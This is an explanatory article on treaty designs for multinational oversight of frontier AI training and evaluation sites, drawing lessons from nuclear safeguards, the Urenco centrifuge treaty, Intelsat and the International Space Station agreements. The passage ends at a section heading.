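# International agreements for shared oversight of frontier AI infrastructure

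## What is shared, and how layered agreements work

International agreements for shared oversight of frontier AI infrastructure give several states a say over the computing sites where developers train and test the most capable AI models. Their designs borrow from earlier arrangements for nuclear inspection, satellite organisations and the International Space Station, which is the fullest example. Many designs have layers, in which a treaty between governments sets principles and rights, agreements between public agencies divide the work, and detailed arrangements cover a particular site or task.

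The states that might join start from unequal positions. The United States hosts most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from a research group that tracks AI, puts 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 there and about 10% in China, its rival. The United States also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Britain has no comparable site but wants to test models before its citizens use them, and has a government institute to do so. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union has stricter law than the United States. Its AI Act is binding and carries fines,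 which the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts with the voluntary commitments on which Washington then relied. All these governments can ask for "access" and mean different things by it, and in 2026 access became a matter of open dispute.

### The sites and what they produce

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those no more than a year behind the state of the art. A treaty with a fixed list of models would go out of date within months. A relative definition avoids that problem but requires someone to measure how far behind each model is.

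Compute is the processing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) distinguishes between how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many systems are open to distant users through cloud services and that some belong to owners headquartered abroad. The host state, the owner and the developer may therefore fall under three different legal systems, and an agreement addressed only to the host state may not reach the owner or the developer.

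Training infrastructure is the chips, data centres, power and software that produce a model. Evaluation infrastructure is what outsiders or the developer's own staff need to measure what the model can do and how it behaves: secure computers, test sets, access to the model and people who know how to use all three. The two can be in different countries, and the model's weights may or may not be transferred between them. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Once a copy leaves a data centre, the guards and inspectors there lose much of their control over the model.

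### Five kinds of access

The simplest form of sharing is physical access to the data center. Visitors can count chips, read power meters and inspect the locks. They learn that the machines exist and are running, but very little about what the machines compute.

Computing time is a different kind of shared resource. A partner with a quota of hours on someone else's chips can train or test its own models remotely, but it learns nothing about other users' models.

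A third possibility is to let the tester query a model through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, the tester sees outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and may get a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, and lets the tester retrain the model on chosen data. White-box access adds the model's internal activations and its gradients, which are the signals that steer training. Deeper access is useful because queries alone cannot cover the space of possible inputs, so a dangerous capability can stay hidden. It also risks leaking information about the model. Word probabilities can reveal its size and architecture, and a skilled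 tester might reconstruct some of the weights from activations and gradients. Charnock and colleagues think technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably contain this risk, but their evidence comes mostly from other industries, where the outsiders given access were seldom foreign governments.

Access to the weights means holding a copy of them, but "white-box access" may not. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposal for investigating AI systems after incidents, uses "white-box" to mean possession of the weights and of the data and settings behind them. In the scheme of Charnock and colleagues, a tester can have white-box access while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An agreement that promised "white-box access" without defining the term would leave open whether a foreign institute may keep a copy of the model.

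The last category is the records of a training run: the data, the settings, the intermediate versions of the model and the log of how compute was used. Investigators can use them to establish facts about the past that are hard or impossible to learn by testing a finished model, such as whether a developer stayed under an agreed limit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training processes and compute allocation, along with governance records and staff interviews. An outside regulator who arrives after an incident typically has none of this. The forensic scheme treats that regulator as the standard example of a black-box investigator, who can get more access only if the holder of the model cooperates. An agreement made beforehand could require that cooperation.

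Any of these rights can also be granted for too short a time to be useful. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers have often had about a week.

### Design, development and operation

The station's founding treaty covers "detailed design, development, operation, and utilization", and the same division works for AI if utilization counts as part of operation. During design, the partners agree on the site's specifications, security level and safety limits, such as the largest training run they will permit or the findings that would require them to stop one. Development covers building the site and training the model. Operation covers testing, release, running and, if necessary, shutdown.

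The fit is imperfect because a site goes through design once, but each model trained there has its own cycle, so one model may be in operation while its successor is in development on neighbouring racks. Models also change shortly before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day test that the testers never saw the released version, and Brundage and colleagues expect some audit findings to become misleading within days or weeks. A right to test once before release is therefore weaker than it looks, and so is a right that begins only at operation, because by then others have chosen the security level and the limits.

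### Owning a site together or inspecting another's

The Institute for Law and AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new bodies and sorts them into seven models. The two that matter most for infrastructure are international joint research and the enforcement of standards or restrictions.

Under joint ownership, states pay for and govern a site together. They have a say from the design phase onward, but they cannot avoid the hardest question, which is who holds the weights. Under inspection, the site stays with its national or private owner, and outsiders check that the owner keeps its commitments. Inspectors mainly need access to the building and the records, and perhaps to an interface, but often not to the weights. Inspection is therefore easier to imagine between rivals, although it gives the inspecting side no share in what the site produces and little influence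 over how it was built.

Real cases mix the two. Each station partner owns the parts it supplied, so even that project consists of national property under common management. The Institute for Law and AI also raises the possibility of a body with a dual mandate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### The three layers

The European Space Agency's guide, *International Space Station legal framework*, describes three levels of agreement: a treaty between governments, memoranda between NASA and each of the other agencies, and bilateral arrangements that assign specific tasks. Agreements for an AI site might be divided in the same way, as follows.

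| | Umbrella treaty | Agency memorandum | Implementing arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Heads of state or government, foreign ministers, or a person with formal powers from the state | The cooperating agencies | The agencies concerned, often only two |
| What it could settle | Purpose, membership, limits on training, rights of access, liability, exit | Which agency handles security and testing, how they decide, shares of computing time | The test dates for one model, the list of cleared staff, the format of the logs |
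| How it changes | Agreement of the governments, often with fresh ratification | Agreement of the agencies that signed | Agreement of the agencies concerned |
| In a conflict | Prevails | Yields to the treaty | Yields to both |

Article 4 of the 1998 station treaty, whose text forms a schedule to the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), sets the order of precedence in the last row. It makes the memoranda subject to the treaty and the implementing arrangements subject to the memoranda. The memorandum between NASA (1998) and the Russian Space Agency cites that article as its basis. Without such a clause, a later agreement can override the one it was meant to sit under. Under Article 30 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets general rules for treaties between states, a later treaty between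 the same parties displaces an earlier one wherever the two conflict, unless one of them specifies that it is subject to the other.

Three more of the convention's rules apply to the four states described at the start. A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it, such as a rival that stays outside. A side deal between the host and the tester cannot reduce the host's obligations to the third partner under the common treaty. And a party may not use its own national law to justify breaking the treaty. A host with secrecy rules or export controls (laws that restrict the transfer of goods, software or technical data to foreigners) will therefore want an exception in the treaty itself, and how far the other partners can rely on their rights may depend on how broad that exception is.

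The treaty at the top layer is slow to amend by default, but the station's drafters partly avoided this by listing the hardware in an annex. Governments can change the annex by written agreement, whereas changes to the body of the treaty need ratification, the formal consent that each state gives through its own constitutional process. An AI treaty could put its compute thresholds and list of sites in a similar annex. Where one of the memoranda sets out rights of an agency that did not sign it, nobody can change that provision without the agency's written consent.

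### Binding and non-binding agreements

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law, while a non-binding one carries only political or moral weight. An agreement's title does not settle whether it is binding. British practice reserves "memorandum of understanding" for non-binding texts, according to drafting guidance published by the Council of Europe, but some other states also use that title for binding ones. The wording is a better clue, since binding texts refer to "parties" who "shall" do things and non-binding texts refer to "participants" who "will" do them.

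In May 2026 a drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on non-binding agreements. Its chair explained in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) that the participants' common intention determines whether an agreement is legally binding. A clause declaring the text non-binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intention, though other provisions may contradict it.

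Agencies can bind their states too. The US federal regulation *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (eCFR, 2023) applies the same tests to an agency's agreement as to a government's: an intention to be bound, real significance, terms specific enough to enforce, and at least two parties. Technical annexes to an umbrella agreement do not normally count as separate international agreements. In the regulation's example, the umbrella agreement promises the sale of 1,000 tractors and a later document covers the first 100. If the umbrella agreement is vague, however, the later document may well count as a separate agreement. If negotiators leave the hard points of an AI treaty to agencies, the substantive legal commitments could therefore end up in agency agreements, which parliaments examine less closely.

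US agencies must consult the State Department, whose lawyers decide whether a text is an international agreement. Since a 2022 amendment, certain non-binding instruments must also go to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments*. The eCFR rules exempt non-binding instruments made under defence or intelligence authorities, which might well include some cooperation on AI security.

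A memorandum between a testing institute and a company is not an international agreement, because both the US criteria and the Commission's draft exclude private firms. It may be a contract under national law or only a statement of intent. Brundage and colleagues note that developers who give outsiders access to non-public information usually do so through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public.

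### Speed against staying power

Treaties are binding, but they take years to negotiate and ratify. The Carnegie Endowment's paper calls this process painstaking and expects early progress on AI to rely on non-binding agreements instead. The first space station treaty, signed in September 1988, entered into force 40 months later, in January 1992, and only between the United States and Japan. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now doubles about every nine months. At that rate, it would grow roughly twentyfold in 40 months.

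The delay was less disruptive than it might appear, because the Canadian and European agencies were also carrying out the 1988 agreement, although it had not entered into force for their governments. The Vienna Convention also lets states apply a treaty provisionally before ratification. Work can begin before a treaty is in force, provided that the agencies trust one another enough to start.

Officials can conclude agency agreements quickly, but a later government can drop them about as quickly, without breaking any legal duty if the text is non-binding. Countries can leave treaties too. A station partner may withdraw on one year's notice, but it must still protect technical data it has already received. The treaty therefore adds warning time and a few obligations that outlast the partnership. For AI, the layered design works only if lower-level agreements can settle the fastest-changing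 matters, such as which models count as frontier and how deeply a tester may examine them, without making the treaty rights meaningless.

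## Nuclear safeguards, enrichment plants and satellites, from 1957

Governments divided decisions between treaties and lower-level agreements long before they planned a space station. Nuclear inspection, which dates from 1957, has the most layers of agreements, and the plants it covers remain nationally or privately owned. The other two early examples were jointly owned. They are Intelsat, a satellite organisation founded in 1964, and Urenco, a uranium enrichment company that grew out of a 1970 treaty between three European governments. All three examples involved technology of military value and members of unequal strength.

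### From the IAEA's statute to a single plant

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and runs safeguards, the inspections that check whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. Its statute authorises safeguards but does not oblige states to accept them on plants they built for themselves. The IAEA's 1968 rules, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), quote the relevant clause, which lets the IAEA safeguard what it supplies, arrangements between states whose parties ask it to, and any activity that a state volunteers. The rules bind a state only once it has an agreement that incorporates them. Agreements of this older type cover named facilities or materials, so a state can have one reactor under inspection and another that is not inspected.

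The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, removed most of that choice. Its members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The IAEA later described this as a shift from specific facilities to the full fuel cycle. The treaty leaves the procedures to a separate agreement between the IAEA and each state. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model for these agreements. Each agreement sets out the inspectors' rights, the limits on those rights and the way to settle disputes, and stays in force for as long as the state belongs to the NPT.

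Subsidiary arrangements under that agreement specify how its procedures apply in one country. The IAEA and the state should have them in force within 90 days of the main agreement. The template, the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), has a general part for the whole country and a separate attachment for each facility. An attachment covers matters such as how often the operator must take inventory and how large a loss the state must report at once. The IAEA and the state can change any part of the arrangements by an exchange of notes, without reopening the main agreement.

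### What a state reports, and when

The template sets a deadline for each phase of a plant's life.

| Phase | What the state must send | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | Preliminary design information | As soon as the state decides to build or to authorise building |
| Design | A questionnaire based on the construction plans | At least 180 days before construction starts |
| Construction | A questionnaire based on the plant as built | At least 180 days before nuclear material first arrives |
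| Operation | Changes in the stock of material | Within 30 days of the end of the month |
| Operation | Results of a stocktaking | Within 30 days of its completion |
| Operation | A special report on unusual losses | Within 72 hours |
| Alteration | Proposed significant changes to the plant | As soon as the state decides on them |

The template's page on design deadlines is dated July 1992, though much of the template dates from 1974. Under the older rule, a state normally had to send design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived, by which time a plant could be almost finished. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA's Board of Governors then asked for design information from the decision to build onwards. Failing to report a half-built enrichment plant, which was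 lawful under the old rule, is a violation under the new one, and the IAEA can raise it years before the plant could produce anything.

The change also led to a dispute over how binding the lower layers are. Iran accepted the new deadline in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it would go back to the old one. The IAEA replied that a state could not do this alone. The model agreement supports the IAEA's reading, since it provides for changes "by agreement between the Agency and the State", but it gives the IAEA no quick way to make a state comply.

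States apply the duty to plant operators through national law. Draft regulations from the UK government (2026) would require an operator to declare the preliminary design to the national regulator as soon as it decides to change the purpose of a nuclear plant. An AI agreement would need similar national laws to bind the companies that own most data centres.

Receiving design information early gives the IAEA little say over the plant. The agency examines the design to work out where to take measurements and where to put seals and cameras, while the state decides what to build and where. Under the 1968 rules, the IAEA may ask a state to stop building or operating a plant only if its Board explicitly decides to do so. Inspectors may not run a facility or give orders to its staff, and under the model agreement they must also avoid delaying its construction.

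During operation the method is bookkeeping. The state keeps the accounts and the IAEA checks them with its own measurements. Each plant has one or more "material balance areas". For each area, the operator takes the opening stock, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and compares the result with what is physically there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − closing stock

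If a plant starts with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, its records should show 550 kg. If a stocktaking finds 548 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. Whether that is alarming depends on how accurate the measurements are, so the IAEA must state the margin of error along with the figure. This method does not suit model weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

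### What inspectors may see

For routine inspections, the model agreement limits inspectors to the records and the "strategic points" listed in the subsidiary arrangements. Inspectors normally give a day's or a week's notice, depending on the plant, but may make some visits unannounced. The agreement also caps inspection time. For reactors, the annual cap is 50 inspector-days multiplied by the number of reactors in the country.

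Several clauses protect the state's secrets. It can keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises and let the IAEA read them there. It can ask for a special balance area around a commercially sensitive process step, so that inspectors account for the material in that area as a unit. It has 30 days to accept or reject each proposed inspector. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board.

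Access beyond the listed points requires a "special inspection" and, in the first instance, the state's agreement. If the two sides disagree, the question can go to the Board or to arbitration, so a state's objections can delay inspectors. If the Board judges an action "essential and urgent", it can skip that process and call on the state to act without delay. The Board can also find that the IAEA is unable to verify that no diversion has taken place, and the state cannot take that finding to arbitration.

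The Board cannot punish anyone, however. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, describes the IAEA as supplying information to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. In its account of Iran, an opposition group exposed the secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspections later confirmed the violations. This seriously limits the evidence for safeguards. The accounting system is strong where a state has declared its material but much weaker at undeclared sites. Since 1997 the IAEA has offered states an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state has to accept it separately.

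### The Treaty of Almelo

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Gas centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or, if they enrich it further, for a bomb. In the late 1960s Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were each developing centrifuges. Of the three, only Britain had nuclear weapons.

A ministerial statement in Hansard (1969), the record of the British parliament, describes the plan. An enrichment organisation based in Britain would own and operate the plants, and a contractor based in Germany would design and build them. The first plants, at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands, would together provide 350 tonnes a year of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A committee of the three governments would supervise both enterprises. The company Urenco grew out of this plan.

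The three governments signed the treaty at Almelo in March 1970. Its text, in the UK Treaty Series' *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives each government one vote on the Joint Committee and requires every decision to be unanimous, so each has a veto. The committee can issue directives on matters within its powers, and the company must carry them out.

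Those powers are extensive at the start of a plant's life. The committee approves the company's founding documents, any change to its membership, the location of major installations, and research programmes that the governments fund jointly. While the company was building the first 350 tonnes of capacity, the committee also approved clauses with major financial implications in the main contracts. Once plants are running, its role narrows to secrecy, safeguards and transfers out of the three countries. No centrifuge equipment, enriched material, licence or technical information from the project may go abroad unless all three governments agree. The company runs the business and, according to the 1969 statement, decides when to expand beyond the initial capacity.

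The governments also agreed not to exploit the centrifuge commercially outside their joint project. A government that wants to start a new commercial research programme must first offer it to the joint company, which has four months to accept. The company received free licences to the governments' existing patents and know-how. A group with one member from each country assessed how much each country had contributed to the first plant design, so that the company could pay royalties accordingly. Partners in an AI project would face the same valuation problem if they brought models and training methods of very different value.

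An annex on secrecy matches the security gradings of the three countries, so that a British SECRET document becomes GEHEIM in Germany and the Netherlands. The receiving state may not lower a document's grading without the sending state's consent. Each government applies its own security law, subject to an agreed minimum, and names an agency to enforce it. A visitor to a restricted area needs clearance at home and written accreditation from the home agency. The accreditation must specify its scope, its duration and the highest grading the visitor may see.

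Disputes go first to the Joint Committee, then to the governments, and then to arbitration if any party to the dispute requests it, "unless any other Contracting Party objects on security grounds". The treaty does not define security grounds and gives nobody the power to review an objection, so one government can keep a sensitive dispute out of arbitration.

### The leak from a subcontractor

The secrecy rules failed within a few years. In 1972, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm that was a subcontractor for the Dutch partner in the centrifuge project. He gained access to centrifuge designs, partly through documents he translated for the project. In 1975 he left for Pakistan, where he helped build the enrichment programme behind its nuclear weapons. He later supplied other countries through a network discussed in a report on Urenco by Bannink, of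 the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy.

The annex deals with leaks mostly by requiring notification. If secrets that one state sent to another get out, the receiving state must tell the sender without delay. If the secrets came from the joint work, it must tell the Joint Committee. Investigation and prosecution "lie entirely within the competence" of the country where the leak took place. The other partners may provide relevant information and have a right to learn the outcome. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction in 1985 because he had not properly received the summons. The treaty gave Britain and West Germany no court of their own in which to pursue the case.

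A stronger committee might not have prevented the leak. Its directives bind the joint company, but it can only call for reports from national security agencies. The design relied on Dutch officials and firms to control what a subcontractor's employee could read. The same dependence would arise at an AI site, where contractors build and maintain much of the equipment. A copy of the weights would also be worth more to a thief than a set of drawings, because it would work without years of engineering.

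### New partners and a plant in the United States

The treaty allows the three governments to bring in other states, but only jointly. In practice they have kept the original treaty and added new ones. In 1992 they signed an agreement with the United States for an enrichment plant there. A second agreement, signed in Paris in 2011, included France, and its preamble, in the text from the UK government, refers to Almelo. These agreements reversed the usual positions, since the United States was the host and the Europeans had secrets to protect on foreign soil.

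France had joined through a treaty signed at Cardiff in July 2005. According to its preamble, published by the UK government, the French company Areva intended to use Urenco's process and had set up a joint venture with Urenco for centrifuge research and development. The Laka Foundation reports that the treaty entered into force on 1 July 2006.

The treaty was designed to make leaving slow. A government could not withdraw in the first ten years and must now give a year's notice. The duties on secrecy, weapons and safeguards continue after withdrawal until the parties agree on replacements. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process* (1970) lists no withdrawals, so all three founders have stayed for more than half a century despite the leak.

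### Intelsat's interim terms

Intelsat began with a much larger gap between its members. The United States led in communications satellites in the early 1960s, and in 1962 Congress passed a law to create a company, Comsat, that would build a global system with other countries. Comsat's own history, COMSAT (1978), describes the company as privately owned and dates its formation to February 1963. Telecommunications carriers held half its shares and the public held the other half, and the US president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

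Eighteen nations attended the final negotiating conference in Washington from 21 to 24 July 1964, according to a note to remarks by US President Johnson (1964). The conference produced an agreement between governments and a "special agreement" that governments or their telecommunications bodies could sign. Both entered into force on 20 August 1964, the day they opened for signature, according to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The first space station treaty later took 40 months to enter into force.

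Intelsat was set up quickly partly because the negotiators put off the hardest arguments. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a Forethought report, recommends Intelsat as a template for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It describes how the United States obtained favourable terms for the first years by promising to renegotiate later, when everyone expected its technical lead to have shrunk. The United States also kept the talks small and left out the United Nations, where it expected pressure for one vote per country and feared that the Soviet Union would stall.

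The negotiators allocated votes by expected use of the system, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60%, and a limit on the combined share of new members kept its share from falling below 50.5%. The United States could therefore block any decision, but fourteen types of important decision needed a further 12.5% of the votes, which meant at least some European support. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so if they sided with the United States, the Europeans could delay such a decision for 60 days but not stop it. Forethought notes that members took most decisions unanimously, which may mean that the rules worked or that they wanted to avoid losing a vote.

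Comsat managed the system under an interim committee on which it also represented the United States. Members supplied capital for the system and paid to use it. In exchange, they received service, a return on their investment and free access to the project's inventions and technical data. Comsat awarded contracts to develop the satellites competitively.

### The definitive agreements of 1973

The renegotiation opened in 1969 and took two years. It again produced two texts, a treaty and an operating agreement, which entered into force in February 1973. States are the "parties" to the treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971). Each state either signs the operating agreement itself or names a public or private telecommunications body to sign as its "signatory". The state's own law governs its relationship with that signatory. The treaty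 sets out purposes and institutions, and the operating agreement covers capital, valuation and payment.

Three bodies share the decisions. The Assembly of Parties, in which each state has one vote, considers general policy and long-term objectives. The Meeting of Signatories sets general rules on access, capacity and charges. Each signatory has one vote there under Article VIII, although Forethought's summary describes the votes as weighted. The Board of Governors has about twenty members plus some extra regional seats, and is responsible for the "design, development, construction, establishment, operation and maintenance" of the satellites. No body may interfere with a power the agreements assign to another, so the governments in the Assembly cannot overrule the Board on which satellite to buy.

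A signatory's investment share equals its percentage of all use of the system, subject to a small minimum. Its governor's voting share on the Board is the part of that investment share that comes from international telephone and similar public services. No governor may cast more than 40% of the votes, and the Board distributes any excess equally among the other governors.

If the Board could not reach unanimity, an important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their shares. On a board of twenty with the American governor at the 40% cap, the other nineteen would hold 60% of the votes, which is less than two-thirds, but seventeen of them could still pass a decision by number alone. To be sure of blocking a decision, the United States therefore needed three other governors on its side, whereas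 before 1973 it had needed none.

### How management passed from Comsat to Intelsat

The definitive agreement took management away from Comsat in stages. Comsat kept technical and operational management under a contract that ended six years after entry into force, in February 1979. A secretary general handled the remaining management duties and kept the Board informed, but had no authority over Comsat and could only observe its major contract negotiations. The Board had four years to recommend a permanent structure, and the Assembly had to adopt one within five. A director general, appointed by the Board and confirmed by the Assembly, was to take over by the end of 1976 and supervise Comsat for the last two years of its contract.

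This gave Intelsat time to build up its own staff without interrupting the service, but it also meant the other members gained control only after the main technical choices had been made. By 1969 Intelsat's satellites covered every continent. They were in geostationary orbit, which the US government had wanted partly because it suited simple ground stations in developing countries. The Board that took charge in 1973 inherited this system. Forethought concludes that the United States was willing to give up later influence in exchange for control over such early decisions. At a shared AI site, a promise to renegotiate the votes later would be worth much less if the first members had already fixed the security level, the chip supplier and the rules on who holds the weights.

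Intelsat's members could also build satellites of their own. The interim terms had ruled out regional systems, but under the 1971 agreement, a member planning a separate international system had to consult the Assembly, which would check for technical interference and for "significant economic harm" to Intelsat. The Assembly had six months to respond and could only make recommendations. Regional satellites and then fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

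The treaty arrangement continued after the intergovernmental satellite business ended. A smaller organisation of governments, ITSO, still oversees the orbital positions and radio frequencies that its members regard as a common heritage. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) concerns an amendment that its assembly approved for that purpose in 2007.

### What the layers controlled

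The three designs put the same kinds of decision at different levels.

| | Nuclear safeguards | Almelo and Urenco | Intelsat after 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty between governments | The duty to accept inspection | Weapons ban, secrecy, vetoes, exit | Purpose, institutions, votes |
| Middle layer | Each state's agreement with the IAEA: rights and limits of inspectors | Committee decisions and directives | Operating agreement: shares, capital, payment |
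| Lowest layer | Subsidiary arrangements and facility attachments | Company contracts and plans | Contracts for satellites and management |
| Who decides to build | The state or its companies | The company, with committee approval of the site | The Board of Governors |
| Who controls operation | The plant's operator, under inspection | The company, under directives | Comsat at first, then the director general |

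Only the nuclear chain has a separate document for each plant, so it most closely matches the space station's implementing arrangements. At Almelo the middle layer is a standing committee, which can respond to a new problem by issuing a directive, whereas the other two chains would need a new text or a formal vote. However, any one government can block the directive.

### Strong partners and distrusted ones

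The NPT largely exempts its strongest members. The five states it recognises as nuclear powers have no duty to accept safeguards, which worried industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan in the 1960s. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to open their nuclear activities to the IAEA, except those with direct significance for national security. The offers helped to win over the other industrial states, although they were voluntary and the two governments decided what the exception covered. Nuclear strength also matters on the IAEA's Board, where, according to Wasil and colleagues, states with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the 35 seats.

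The Almelo treaty gave its three members equal votes and equal rights to invest. The governments promised that nothing from the project would help a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and the definition of such states expressly includes "any State bound by this Agreement". In 1970 that meant West Germany and the Netherlands. They also promised that the joint company would not produce weapons-grade uranium for bombs, including at its plant in Britain. To check both promises, the treaty relies on European and British accounting systems and on any safeguards agreements that its members have with the IAEA. This outside inspection meant that the partners did not have to rely on one another's assurances.

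Intelsat had no comparable outside check. Its main rival, the Soviet Union, was not a member and in 1971 launched a competing organisation, Intersputnik, which stayed small. By contrast, the IAEA had 178 member states in 2024, including some that regard one another as enemies. These are only three cases, but they fit the expectation that it is easier to include rivals in inspection than in joint ownership.

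All three designs largely excluded military activity. A state under NPT safeguards may withdraw nuclear material for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. The IAEA must agree to the timing and reporting arrangements, but this gives it no access to the secret work. Almelo bans only competing commercial programmes, which appears to leave Britain's weapons work unaffected. The 1971 Intelsat agreement does not apply to separate satellites used solely for national security, but US arms export rules still made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military satellite programmes, according to Forethought. Negotiators could make these exceptions because military satellites and weapons material were, at least in principle, separate from their civilian counterparts. The same AI model, however, can write commercial software and search for weaknesses in another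 state's networks, so a military exception in an AI treaty could cover the systems that the partners most want to oversee.

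## The space station agreements of 1988 and 1998: who designs, builds and operates

The space station partners owned their parts of the station separately but managed the whole together, a combination none of the earlier designs had attempted. Much of their agreements therefore concerns where one partner's authority ends. The partners were also far from equal. The United States had started the project and intended to be able to run its core of the station alone if every other partner left.

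### From bilateral drafts to one treaty

In January 1984 President Reagan directed NASA, the US space agency, to build a permanently crewed station within a decade and invited friendly countries to join. NASA had been discussing possible uses of a station with the Canadian, European and Japanese space agencies since about 1980, according to a 2013 ASK Magazine interview with Lyn Wigbels, one of NASA's negotiators. In 1985 the agencies agreed on memoranda for the preliminary design, without an overarching treaty.

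Europe had reason to want a treaty as well as a memorandum. The European Space Agency (ESA) had built Spacelab, a laboratory that flew inside the US space shuttle, under an agreement between agencies. The ESA lawyers Ferrazzani and Farand, in *A European Perspective on Lessons Learned from the Intergovernmental Agreement*, report that NASA could impose requirements and changes on ESA, which lost adequate control over its costs and schedule. They give three reasons for adding a treaty for the space station: each partner would spend billions over many years, the agencies expected the project to last about 30 years, and some questions, such as jurisdiction and liability, were beyond the powers of a space agency.

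Negotiations began in 1986 with a separate draft treaty between the United States and each partner. The US delegation had to travel from capital to capital, asking each government to accept changes that another had just negotiated. At the end of 1987, the governments agreed to negotiate one treaty together, as the other partners wished. Ferrazzani and Farand suggest that a leading state may prefer bilateral talks because they are easier to control.

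Control was also the main substantive issue. In December 1986 an opinion piece in The Christian Science Monitor, *Working together to soar far into space*, described the talks with Europe as deadlocked. In February 1987 the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 257* (1987) instructed US negotiators to let partners take part in decisions that affected them, but preserve the US ability to make "unilateral decisions where necessary". Two months later the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, wrote that the United States should be ready to drop its partners if they insisted on an equal say in operations or a ban on American military activities. His letter appears in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987), which puts the planned contributions at $2 billion from Europe, $1 billion from Japan and $800 million from Canada.

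The same directive told the negotiators to use the upper agreement for commitments that only governments could make and, where possible, the lower one for technical matters. Government and agency talks ran in parallel, which Wigbels considers essential because governments alone might have chosen something unworkable, and agencies alone might have designed a programme that their governments rejected. The governments signed the treaty on 29 September 1988. NASA signed its memoranda with Europe and Canada the same day and its memorandum with Japan the following March.

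### Why Russia's entry required a new treaty

In 1993, after another redesign of the station, the United States proposed bringing in Russia, which had long experience running its own station, Mir. The partners issued a formal invitation on 6 December, and Russia accepted eleven days later. The 1988 treaty had no clause that let another state join, so the governments had to amend or replace it.

They planned to change only what Russia's entry made necessary. The talks still took fifteen rounds, from April 1994 to December 1996, and produced so many amendments that the governments decided to write a new text. The old treaty was in force only for the United States and Japan, so strictly only they could amend it, but all the partners and Russia took part in the negotiations. Meanwhile, NASA more than ten times agreed changes to the memoranda with its three original partners and then took the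 result to the Russian Space Agency. An interim agreement between NASA and the Russian agency covered their work from June 1995.

The governments signed the new treaty on 29 January 1998. Most of them also signed a one-page arrangement promising to follow the treaty as far as their own laws allowed until it entered into force. According to Ferrazzani and Farand, the treaty did not enter into force for Europe until early 2007, and the NASA–ESA memorandum followed in January 2008, days before the launch of Columbus, the European laboratory. Europe therefore designed and built its main contribution almost entirely under the provisional arrangement. The arrangement worked, but the partners had already committed large sums and had little to gain from leaving.

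### Three levels with NASA at the centre

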